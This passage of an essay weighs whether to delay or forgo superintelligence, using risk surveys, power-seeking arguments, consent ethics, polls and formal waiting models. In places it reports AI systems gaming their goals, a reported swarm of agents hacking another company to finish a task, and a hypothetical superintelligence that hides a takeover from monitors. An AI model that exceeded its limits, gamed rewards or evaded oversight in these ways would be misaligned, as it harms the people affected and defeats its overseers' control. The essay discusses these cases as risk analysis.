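The 2022 figures come from a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite. Some individuals give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

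These estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a version of the researchers' question before the event began. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are more likely to be worried about it, and people who choose a career in AI may be less likely to be.

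The estimates depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to assume that machines would outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five possible outcomes. On average, the researchers gave 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. This was lower than the 16.2% for the question without that assumption, even though assuming that such powerful AI exists should raise the estimated risk. Most people probably don't have a precise probability in mind until someone asks for one.

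The decision whether to build superintelligence depends on the probability of catastrophe if it is built, which none of the surveys directly measures. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% may think there is only a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century. If all the danger comes from superintelligence, their estimate implies a 10% risk from building it. They may also assume that developers will take years to make it safe, in which case the risk of building it today would be higher still.

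The median can also understate how much danger a group sees. Someone who trusted all the surveyed researchers equally would use the mean of 16.2%, because it gives weight to the minority who are very worried. Even that is far below the certainty Yudkowsky and Soares express. Their claim has to rest on their arguments, because most experts do not share it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be over 70%. But the risks surely overlap, and a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction, so the result shows widespread concern but is not an estimate of p(doom).

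### Whether AIs would seek power

A common argument for a high risk is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable AI would try to take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version of it by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
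3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. They will end up disempowering all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask what happens if somebody does build superintelligence, so we can assume the first two steps. If each of the other four has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8⁴, or 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%. To reach 95% overall, each step would need a probability of almost 99%. These estimates could be too low, since AI might also destroy humanity in some way not on the list.

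Thorstad thinks the inference from "power would be useful to AIs" to "AIs would cause a catastrophe" is much weaker than it looks. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AIs would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would care so little about the consequences that none of their other aims would stop them. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to take over the world.

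Researchers have found many cases where an AI learned the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, whereas language models understand much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

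That is weak evidence about how a more powerful AI would act, because a system can explain why an action is wrong and still do it. In the swarm attack that alarmed Amodei, for example, 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem, the L.A. Times reports. Agents built on modern language models could presumably have explained why hacking was wrong. But breaking into one company is very far from disempowering humanity, so the example doesn't refute Thorstad's main point.

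Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They proved that, for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among nine other states, and we assign ten different rewards to these ten states at random. Shutdown gets the best reward only one time in ten, so a patient agent does better by staying on the other nine times.

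Thorstad objects that the same reasoning would support a ridiculous remedy. This remedy replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", an inescapable network of 100 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. The best reward would then be in Dreamland about 92% of the time, so most agents should go there voluntarily. If we reply that a real agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, we admit that we can learn little about what it will want from counting states.

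His deeper objection is that developers don't give an AI its values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. The important question is how training shapes an AI's values, which the theorem does not model.

Thorstad shows that these arguments don't establish a high risk, but he doesn't show that the risk is low. He considers whether a wide range of AIs would seek catastrophic power, but one sufficiently capable AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 11 traits that at least some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. But respondents disagreed widely about it, and even a probability somewhat below 50% would be alarming if such an AI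 could overpower everyone.

### The evidence from 2026

The OpenAI incident supports the worry that agents will ignore limits when pursuing a task. It happened during a test of how far AI would go to solve a problem, and the agents did not need a malicious goal to behave this way. The L.A. Times describes a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents during the year. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

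OpenAI responded by promising stronger monitoring and temporarily pausing the training of a powerful model. Optimists expect this pattern, in which systems fail, people notice, and companies correct the problem. The incident gives both sides some support. It weakens the claim that ordinary training reliably keeps agents within their instructions, but it also shows that people could still detect and contain the failure.

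It's much less clear whether monitoring will keep working. In the 2023 survey, 61% of researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that AI systems in 2028 would be able to explain the true reasons for their choices in a way users could understand. If monitors can't tell why a system acts as it does, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well with more power.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some of the panel thought that such events would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to expect this, because a superintelligence that planned a takeover would try to give no warning.

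People also disagree about how an AI would kill everyone. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Thomas Larsen, who thinks a superintelligence could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus involves many delicate steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that predictions of doom are too vague to prove or disprove. Xing's argument is persuasive for AI that isn't much better at biology than people are, but less so for a superintelligence, which could make many attempts or use a method nobody has thought of. Even so, to kill everyone the AI would have to succeed against all of humanity, and the evidence in 2026 doesn't make that close to certain.

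### The dangers that would remain

A ban would leave other existential risks in place. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including one in ten from AI, about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. Natural causes add almost nothing. The risks other than AI total roughly 7%, which includes dangers that nobody has yet identified. At that rate, a 30-year halt would involve about a 2% risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI.

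Other forecasters are less worried. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, experts in the 2022 study put the chance of human extinction from any source by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters at 1%. Subtracting the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI leaves about 0.6% for all other causes. On the total view, a 30-year halt would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by even half a percentage point and caused no other problems.

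Catastrophes that people could survive are more likely. In the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill over 10% of the population by 2100, and a 10% chance for AI alone. This suggests that other causes account for about five percentage points, though subtracting medians gives only a rough answer. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't remove all AI risk either, since people could still use weaker AI to help make weapons.

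The economy might also slow as populations shrink. Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), points out that if new ideas come from people, a declining population may eventually stop producing enough of them to raise living standards. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and is proportional to the number of researchers, which falls by 1% a year. All future growth then adds up to 0.02/0.01 = 2 on a logarithmic scale, so living standards would level off at e², or about 7.4 times today's. That would still be a very rich world, and AI that did some of the researchers' work could postpone or prevent the slowdown.

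### How much needs superintelligence

The same panel made forecasts about AI's benefits in June and July 2026, which the institute published in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected the following:

| Measure | Recent level | With slow AI progress | With rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
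| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

About 40% of the improvement in each row would happen even with slow progress. Many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would make the main difference to infectious diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the deaths high. Rapid AI progress could still help by making poor countries richer.

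A ban now would probably leave people with better AI than the slow scenario assumes. AI systems have already solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and the draft agreement would let people keep using existing models. But its limits on training and research would prevent much of the progress in the rapid scenario.

Nobody has measured how much of the hoped-for benefit requires superintelligence. The shares below are judgements based partly on these forecasts, and well-informed people could reasonably choose quite different ones.

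| Hoped-for benefit | Share that needs superintelligence |
| --- | --- |
| Ending extreme poverty this century | A tenth or less |
| Preventing most deaths from today's major diseases this century | A quarter to a half |
| Economic growth far above 2% a year | About half |
| Stopping ageing in time for most people now alive | 80–90% |

Superintelligence is least necessary for ending poverty, because the world already produces enough to do that, and growth and redistribution can end most of it. It is most necessary for stopping ageing, because medicine would have to advance enormously within a few decades. If medicine had a 15% chance of doing so without superintelligence, Bostrom's break-even risk would fall from 97% to 83%.

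The panel's forecasts imply a far lower limit. If everyone now alive gained the full six years of life expectancy with slow progress and the full 16 with rapid progress, people with 40 years left would have 46 or 56. The break-even risk would then be 1 − 46/56, or 18%. The panel also expected people to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives by 2040, however fast AI progressed, which gives little support to the idea that life would soon be twice as good. But the AI in its rapid scenario matches or surpasses the best people, and a true superintelligence might do much more for medicine than such an AI.

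## Consent and human control in two public statements

Most of the arguments so far compare how good different futures would be. Some people object to superintelligence for reasons this comparison leaves out. They ask who agreed to take the risk, and who would run the world afterwards if everything went well. Campaigners raised the first question in a statement in October 2025, and OpenAI raised the second in November 2026.

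The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people with widely differing politics have signed it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signatories, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice also signed.

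The condition about scientific consensus concerns risk, but the condition about public buy-in would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, which the public could reject for any reason. The signatories differ in which condition they stress. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity for permission. Neither condition has a precise test. The signatories do not specify whose public must agree, how large a majority would count as strong, or who would measure it.

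### When a risk to others needs their agreement

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release a new model. Altman doesn't know the probability of disaster, he is risking eight billion lives instead of four, and unlike the driver, he hasn't asked the people he is putting at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger obligation than the driver to hold back.

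In this example, jumping would be foolish even if everyone agreed to it, because a passenger with 40 years left who takes a 1% risk of death loses about five months of expected life to save five minutes. To test whether consent matters in itself, we need a gamble that is good for the people who bear the risk, such as an operation that would add ten years to a patient's life expectancy. The surgeon still may not operate if the patient is a competent adult who refuses, so an expected benefit doesn't replace consent when we can ask for it.

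Outside medicine, however, people endanger one another all the time without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and most of us accept this because the risk is small, we benefit from the same freedom, and insurance can compensate the victims. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, and nobody should need permission for that. Building superintelligence differs from driving on each count. The risk may be large, a catastrophe would affect everyone while success might benefit only some, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

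It's harder to say how much it matters that everyone would die together. An AI with a one in a million chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll, about 8,000, as a vaccine given to all eight billion people that kills one in a million. Jones's models judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person, and by that standard the two are equal. The vaccine is worse if we go by the complaints of actual victims, because it will almost certainly have some. People who think the AI is worse must be giving weight to humanity's survival, which isn't part of any individual's complaint.

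The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Unlike the break-even risk, it can include anything the person cares about, and people with the same forecasts can choose different numbers. Häggström declines to give his own, but thinks it is well below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He also warns against applying the number separately to each new model, because if every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

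Consent in the medical sense can't work for a decision like whether to build transformative AI. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that giving every affected person a right to refuse would amount to prohibiting any large project. Hansson adds that anything weaker isn't informed consent, because people can't opt out. A universal veto would have blocked much of the technology that made people rich. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, Häggström set the minimum for consent at a solid majority of the world's population.

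Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to, and nobody can yet tell them how large the risk is. Häggström thinks current safety tests can't determine this, because testers can't try every situation a model will be used in and have to run the model inside the company before they know whether running it is safe. The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, is a precedent for going ahead despite such uncertainty. Beforehand, physicists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely but wanted more research, and the test went ahead without it.

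### Can an expected benefit stand in for consent?

Someone could reply that building superintelligence is in everyone's interest, so everyone would agree to it if they thought about it clearly. On Bostrom's figures, building it is in the interest of people now alive over a wide range of risks. Even a young person with 60 years left would have a longer life expectancy with superintelligence, as long as the risk of death was below about 96%.

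But a longer life expectancy benefits a person only to the extent that they want it. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% is not made better off by their own standards just because the recommended risk is 50% under a formula that counts only years of life. Hypothetical consent is most useful when we can't ask people, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient, and even then the doctor should follow the patient's known wishes. Here most adults can answer for themselves. The argument is better for young children, who can't consent to either choice, but their parents would presumably want a say.

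A stronger reply is that forgoing superintelligence also imposes deaths on people who did not consent to them. If superintelligence could have saved people who will otherwise die of age or disease, a ban takes away their only chance, and an 80-year-old who would take the gamble cannot veto the ban. On this view, people who demand consent only for building superintelligence assume that the status quo needs no justification.

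One answer is that allowing people to die of old age is not as bad as killing them. Suppose a dying man could be saved only by an experiment that might release a deadly virus into his city. His neighbours don't need his agreement to refuse the experiment, but they owe him whatever safer help they can give. This suggests that people who would impose a new risk need a stronger justification than people who decline to accept it.

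The example is less convincing if all the neighbours are dying too and the experiment could cure them, which is closer to the situation Bostrom describes. Some would want to take the risk and others wouldn't, so either choice would override somebody. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore rule out both options, and the neighbours would need a fair way of deciding together, such as a vote.

Even if the vote is fair, a decision to build may be impossible to reverse, while people who decide to wait can vote again the next year. But at Bostrom's rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay, and superintelligence might have prevented some of those deaths. If consent is what matters, each generation should be able to reconsider. A permanent ban would therefore be harder to justify by consent than a delay, because it would also bind later generations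 who had never agreed to it.

### A duty to develop beneficial technology

If people have a right to the benefits of technology, refusing to create it might wrong them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh come close to this position in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026). They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that people should design, develop and distribute it accordingly. They base this on human rights, beneficence, the unfairness of people's prospects depending on where they were born, the shared history of human knowledge, and injustice in the world economy.

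They compare obstetric forceps with the seat belt. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. To protect their business, they kept the instrument secret for more than three generations. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. The seat belt has saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

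The Chamberlens did wrong because they had a working instrument, the forceps, and let people die to make money. It doesn't follow that someone who declines to invent a dangerous instrument also does wrong. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would work as its makers intended, and refusing to build it might protect the people who would otherwise benefit. Anyone who argues from a right to share in technology to a duty to build superintelligence would have to show that the duty holds despite a serious risk of killing the people it is owed to. The forceps case can't establish this because the forceps didn't put London's whole population at risk.

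Another limit of the argument from human rights, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, is that it is strongest where people lack food, shelter or basic medicine and weakens once they have them. One person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day, so the claim is urgent, but ending poverty is the benefit that least requires superintelligence. A right to basic health care is much less likely to include a right to live for 1,400 years. The other four arguments may extend further, though they too are more directly about sharing technology than creating it.

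Their claim strengthens the case for asking people first. A farmer in Malawi would be exposed to the danger from superintelligence even if she never received the medicine. If success would add ten years to the lives of the rich and nothing to hers, her break-even risk is zero. Anyone who justifies the gamble by its benefit to each person therefore has to show how each person would receive that benefit.

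### What the public says

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the pollsters Bryson Gillette, gives the most direct evidence. The pollsters surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would greatly outperform the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, that its proponents expected "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks".

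| Opinion on superhuman AI | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| Nobody should ever develop it (included in the 64%) | 30% |
| Companies should develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to develop it | 58% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a bad reason to develop it | 22% |
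| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 66% |

At least 24% of respondents must have accepted both the hope of ending death and the danger of extinction as good reasons, since the two shares add up to 124%. They rated each reason separately, so we can't tell from their answers how much risk they would take for a longer life. People also preferred the more modest goal of curing diseases, which 83% called a good reason to develop AI at the level of human experts.

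The 64% reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines about 34% who want to wait before building superintelligence with 30% who chose "never". The second group may object to superintelligence even if it is safe, or may doubt that anybody could prove it safe. If none of them changed their minds, support for building it could not rise above 70% in the United States. The institute organised the statement that the poll supports, and its president, Max Tegmark, went beyond the evidence when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", including people who were unsure or were content with normal business development.

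Other polls find similar unease, though none measures opinion about forgoing superintelligence. YouGov found in March 2025 that 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, and Quinnipiac University found a month later that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, against 38% who expected the opposite. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. These polls also covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, so they can't establish Häggström's global majority.

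### Why control might matter even if everyone lived well

OpenAI's statement is about a future that could satisfy everyone's material needs. OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The company would rather never build superintelligence than give up control, and thinks every leading developer should make the same commitment.

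One practical reason to keep control is that people who can remove their rulers can correct mistakes, including mistakes about whether the rulers are benevolent. If we assume the AI would govern well forever, this reason disappears, so anyone who still objects must value self-government for its own sake. An adult with a wise and generous guardian might live better than one who makes her own decisions, but she would have reason to resent depending on the guardian's goodwill, even if the guardian never interfered. A nation governed well by a foreign empire might want independence for the same reason.

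*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule everyone and hopes it will be benevolent. The employee doesn't prefer this outcome, but he sees no alternative and thinks it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave people little room to determine their own lives. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes Amodei as similarly arguing that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", even if autocrats were more efficient.

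Most people already have very little control over the future. One vote rarely decides an election, and billions of people can't vote their government out. An AI that handled defence and the economy might leave individuals freer to choose their work, friends and beliefs than many governments do. People could therefore lose collective control and still control their own lives, although an AI that could not be removed could take away that freedom too.

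We can estimate how much self-government would have to be worth to outweigh an end to disease. Suppose people now alive can expect *N* years without AI rule and *G* years with it, and that self-government makes up a share *s* of each year's value. They should keep control if *G*(1 − *s*) < *N*, or *s* > 1 − *N*/*G*. The threshold 1 − *N*/*G* is also the break-even risk when death counts as zero, because losing a fifth of every year's value lowers expected value as much as a one in five chance of losing all the years.

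| What AI rule would add | Years without and with it | Share of each year's value that self-government must be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten years of life | 46 and 56 | 18% |
| An end to most disease, adding 20 years | 40 and 60 | 33% |
| An end to ageing, with future years discounted at 3% | 18 and 33, after discounting | 44% |
| An end to ageing, with every year equal | 40 and 1,400 | 97% |

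It is reasonable to prefer 40 years in a self-governing world to 60 under a kindly AI, though many people would choose the 60. A share of 97% is much less believable. It implies that life without self-government is barely worth living, but billions of people live under dictators and still value their lives. So if control is one good among others, it can outweigh an end to most disease more easily than an end to ageing. The comparison also assumes that people can't have the cures without the AI ruler, but weaker AI could provide many of them.

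One can avoid these trade-offs by making human control a condition that no benefit may override. OpenAI's wording suggests this, but the company can't apply the condition to every small chance of losing control, since any superintelligence would carry some chance and OpenAI is still trying to build one. The condition makes more sense as a rule against deliberately handing over power, but that rule doesn't settle how much risk of accidentally losing control is acceptable, which is what most of the dispute about building superintelligence concerns.

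Consent and control can also conflict. If 80% of humanity voted to let a benevolent AI govern permanently, the public would have consented to giving up human control of the future. Someone who cares mainly about consent might accept the result, but it would violate OpenAI's commitment. There is some reason to reject it even on grounds of consent, because an irreversible vote would deny the same choice to everyone born afterwards.

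### Limits on how intelligent AI may become

OpenAI wants limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, but it doesn't propose to stop building AI. It wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the AI. Altman writes in a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026) that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. He thinks society will eventually have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

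Such a limit would mean partly forgoing superintelligence, because it allows some kinds but rules out the most capable, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI doesn't say where the limit would be, so any estimate of what would be lost depends on guesses. Suppose the limit is low enough that AI does about as much for medicine as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected from rapid progress. People now alive would then have about 56 years left instead of 40. Suppose also that stopping ageing in time for them would give them 1,400 years, that AI below the limit has some chance of doing this, and that superintelligence without a limit would certainly do it if it didn't kill them.

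| Chance that limited AI stops ageing in time | Value given up if every year counts equally | Value given up at a 3% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 86% | 32% |
| 30% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 38% | 14% |

The middle row seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out the others. In that row, if limited AI had a 5% risk of killing everyone, people who discount the future at 3% should want the limit if AI without one had a risk above 29%. For people who count every year equally, the threshold is 69%. These figures assume a permanent limit. If people raised the limit once they knew how to do so safely, they would lose only the time spent waiting. On the total view, people might lose little even under a permanent limit, provided that they could still settle space and thrive there with limited AI.

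OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and uses it alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Neither number is a direct comparison of AI with people, because a program can be excellent at predicting the next word and still be worse than a person at most jobs.

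Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that loss does not measure the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to write code and solve problems. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026), gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models.

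| Model | Loss | Score on a general index of capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. A limit on the first stage of training, he added, might push them to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, external auditors working inside companies, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor.

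These are good objections to using loss alone, but OpenAI does not propose that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes someone at the evaluation group METR who prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers addresses that problem by restricting research as well as computing power.

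### Whether the companies can keep these promises

Critics doubt that either company has a way to keep people in charge. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November on a dispute over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box", a phrase from an old Anthropic slide. Amodei replied that handing government to AI would be a terrible idea. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for a handover can fairly be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders.

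Whether Amodei has a way to avoid AI rule matters more than whether he sincerely opposes it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has consistently opposed AI rule, but thinks no company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and staying in control of it. He knows of no stable way to avoid a handover except not building it. He quotes an OpenAI employee who observes that organisations tend to hand more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals were. People could therefore lose control gradually, without any company breaking a promise never to surrender it.

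In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, another critic argues that the companies have already made the most important choice, whether to build the technology at all, and ask the public only how to adjust it. A democratic process, the critic says, would start with that choice. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, which wants society to decide how far AI should exceed people but keeps building it in the meantime.

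Promises to slow down are also hard to check. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. OpenAI's account of pausing its most capable models in September is hard to check for the same reasons. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

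Critics of the campaigners' prohibition usually object that other countries would ignore it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei likewise calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone, which would remove the objection about rivals.

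Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of two competing states. A state that races is more likely to win, but winning this way carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and small differences in speed matter a great deal, their formula implies that a state should join the other in pausing as long as it considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Under the same assumptions, it should pause while the other races only if it considers losing control at least about 8.9 times as bad. A government that considered extinction twice as bad as victory is good would therefore keep to a mutual pause but would not pause alone.

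The model assumes that pausing removes all of the danger, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute. But the gap between the two thresholds helps explain why OpenAI wants common standards, and why a government could reasonably support a worldwide ban while refusing to be the first to stop.

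## Models of waiting, and how waiting can become never

Building superintelligence would probably be irreversible, but people who wait can usually still build it later. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

Suppose success is worth 100, catastrophe 0 and never building 40. The risk of catastrophe is either 10% or 90%, and people think both equally likely. Building now is worth 50 on average, so it beats never building. Now suppose people can wait and learn which risk they face. If it is 10%, they will build, which is worth 90. If it is 90%, building is worth only 10, so they will never build, which is worth 40. Waiting is therefore worth 65 on average, even though the technology is no safer.

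In this example, waiting is better as long as it loses less than 15 points, but it might lose more. If the risk is that people lose the chance to build and are left with 40 points, waiting is still better when the chance of that is below 60%. If the risk is that something else destroys the world first, waiting is better only when the chance is below 23%.

The information also has to be reliable enough to act on. If people rely on a test that is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is worth 57. If the test is wrong more than 37.5% of the time, they should build now. Bostrom adds that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers will let the results affect the launch. No result would change some people's minds. A total utilitarian who thinks never building is worth almost nothing would build even at a 90% risk, so for them the reason to wait is to make superintelligence safer.

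### Waiting for the sake of humanity's survival

Bostrom cites a very simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Its planner cares only about whether humanity survives permanently. Each year of waiting makes superintelligence safer but exposes humanity to another year of risk from other causes. Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence would end that risk.

Let *b* be the background risk per year, *p*₀ the risk from launching superintelligence today, and *r* the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. The chance that humanity survives for *t* years and then survives the launch is

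*P*(*t*) = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

Setting the derivative to zero, and writing *p* for the risk at launch, gives

*rp* = *b*(1 − *p*), or *p* = *b* / (*b* + *r*).

The planner should launch when the two sides of the first equation are equal. The left side is how much another year of research would lower the risk of the launch. The right side is a year's background risk multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded.

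Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that *r* is 0.105, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. The planner should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9%, which takes 29 years. Waiting until then gives humanity a 96% chance of survival, compared with 80% if the planner launches today. Bostrom's formula for people now alive has almost the same form, but it replaces the 0.1% background risk with a death rate of 2.5% a year. Under that formula, the planner should launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%.

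| Background risk per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Humanity's chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84.4% |

A government that fears destruction in a war might reason as in the last row, even if the background risk to humanity as a whole is only 0.1% a year. It would then launch about 21 years earlier than is best for everyone else. Safety research could even backfire, because a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% might persuade this government to launch at once. Without the technique, it would have waited, and other countries could have used that time to negotiate a longer wait.

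A constant background risk would eventually kill everyone, so the planner should prefer even a very dangerous launch to never building transformative AI. This preference no longer holds if people can make the world safe enough by other means.

### When nobody knows how fast safety will improve

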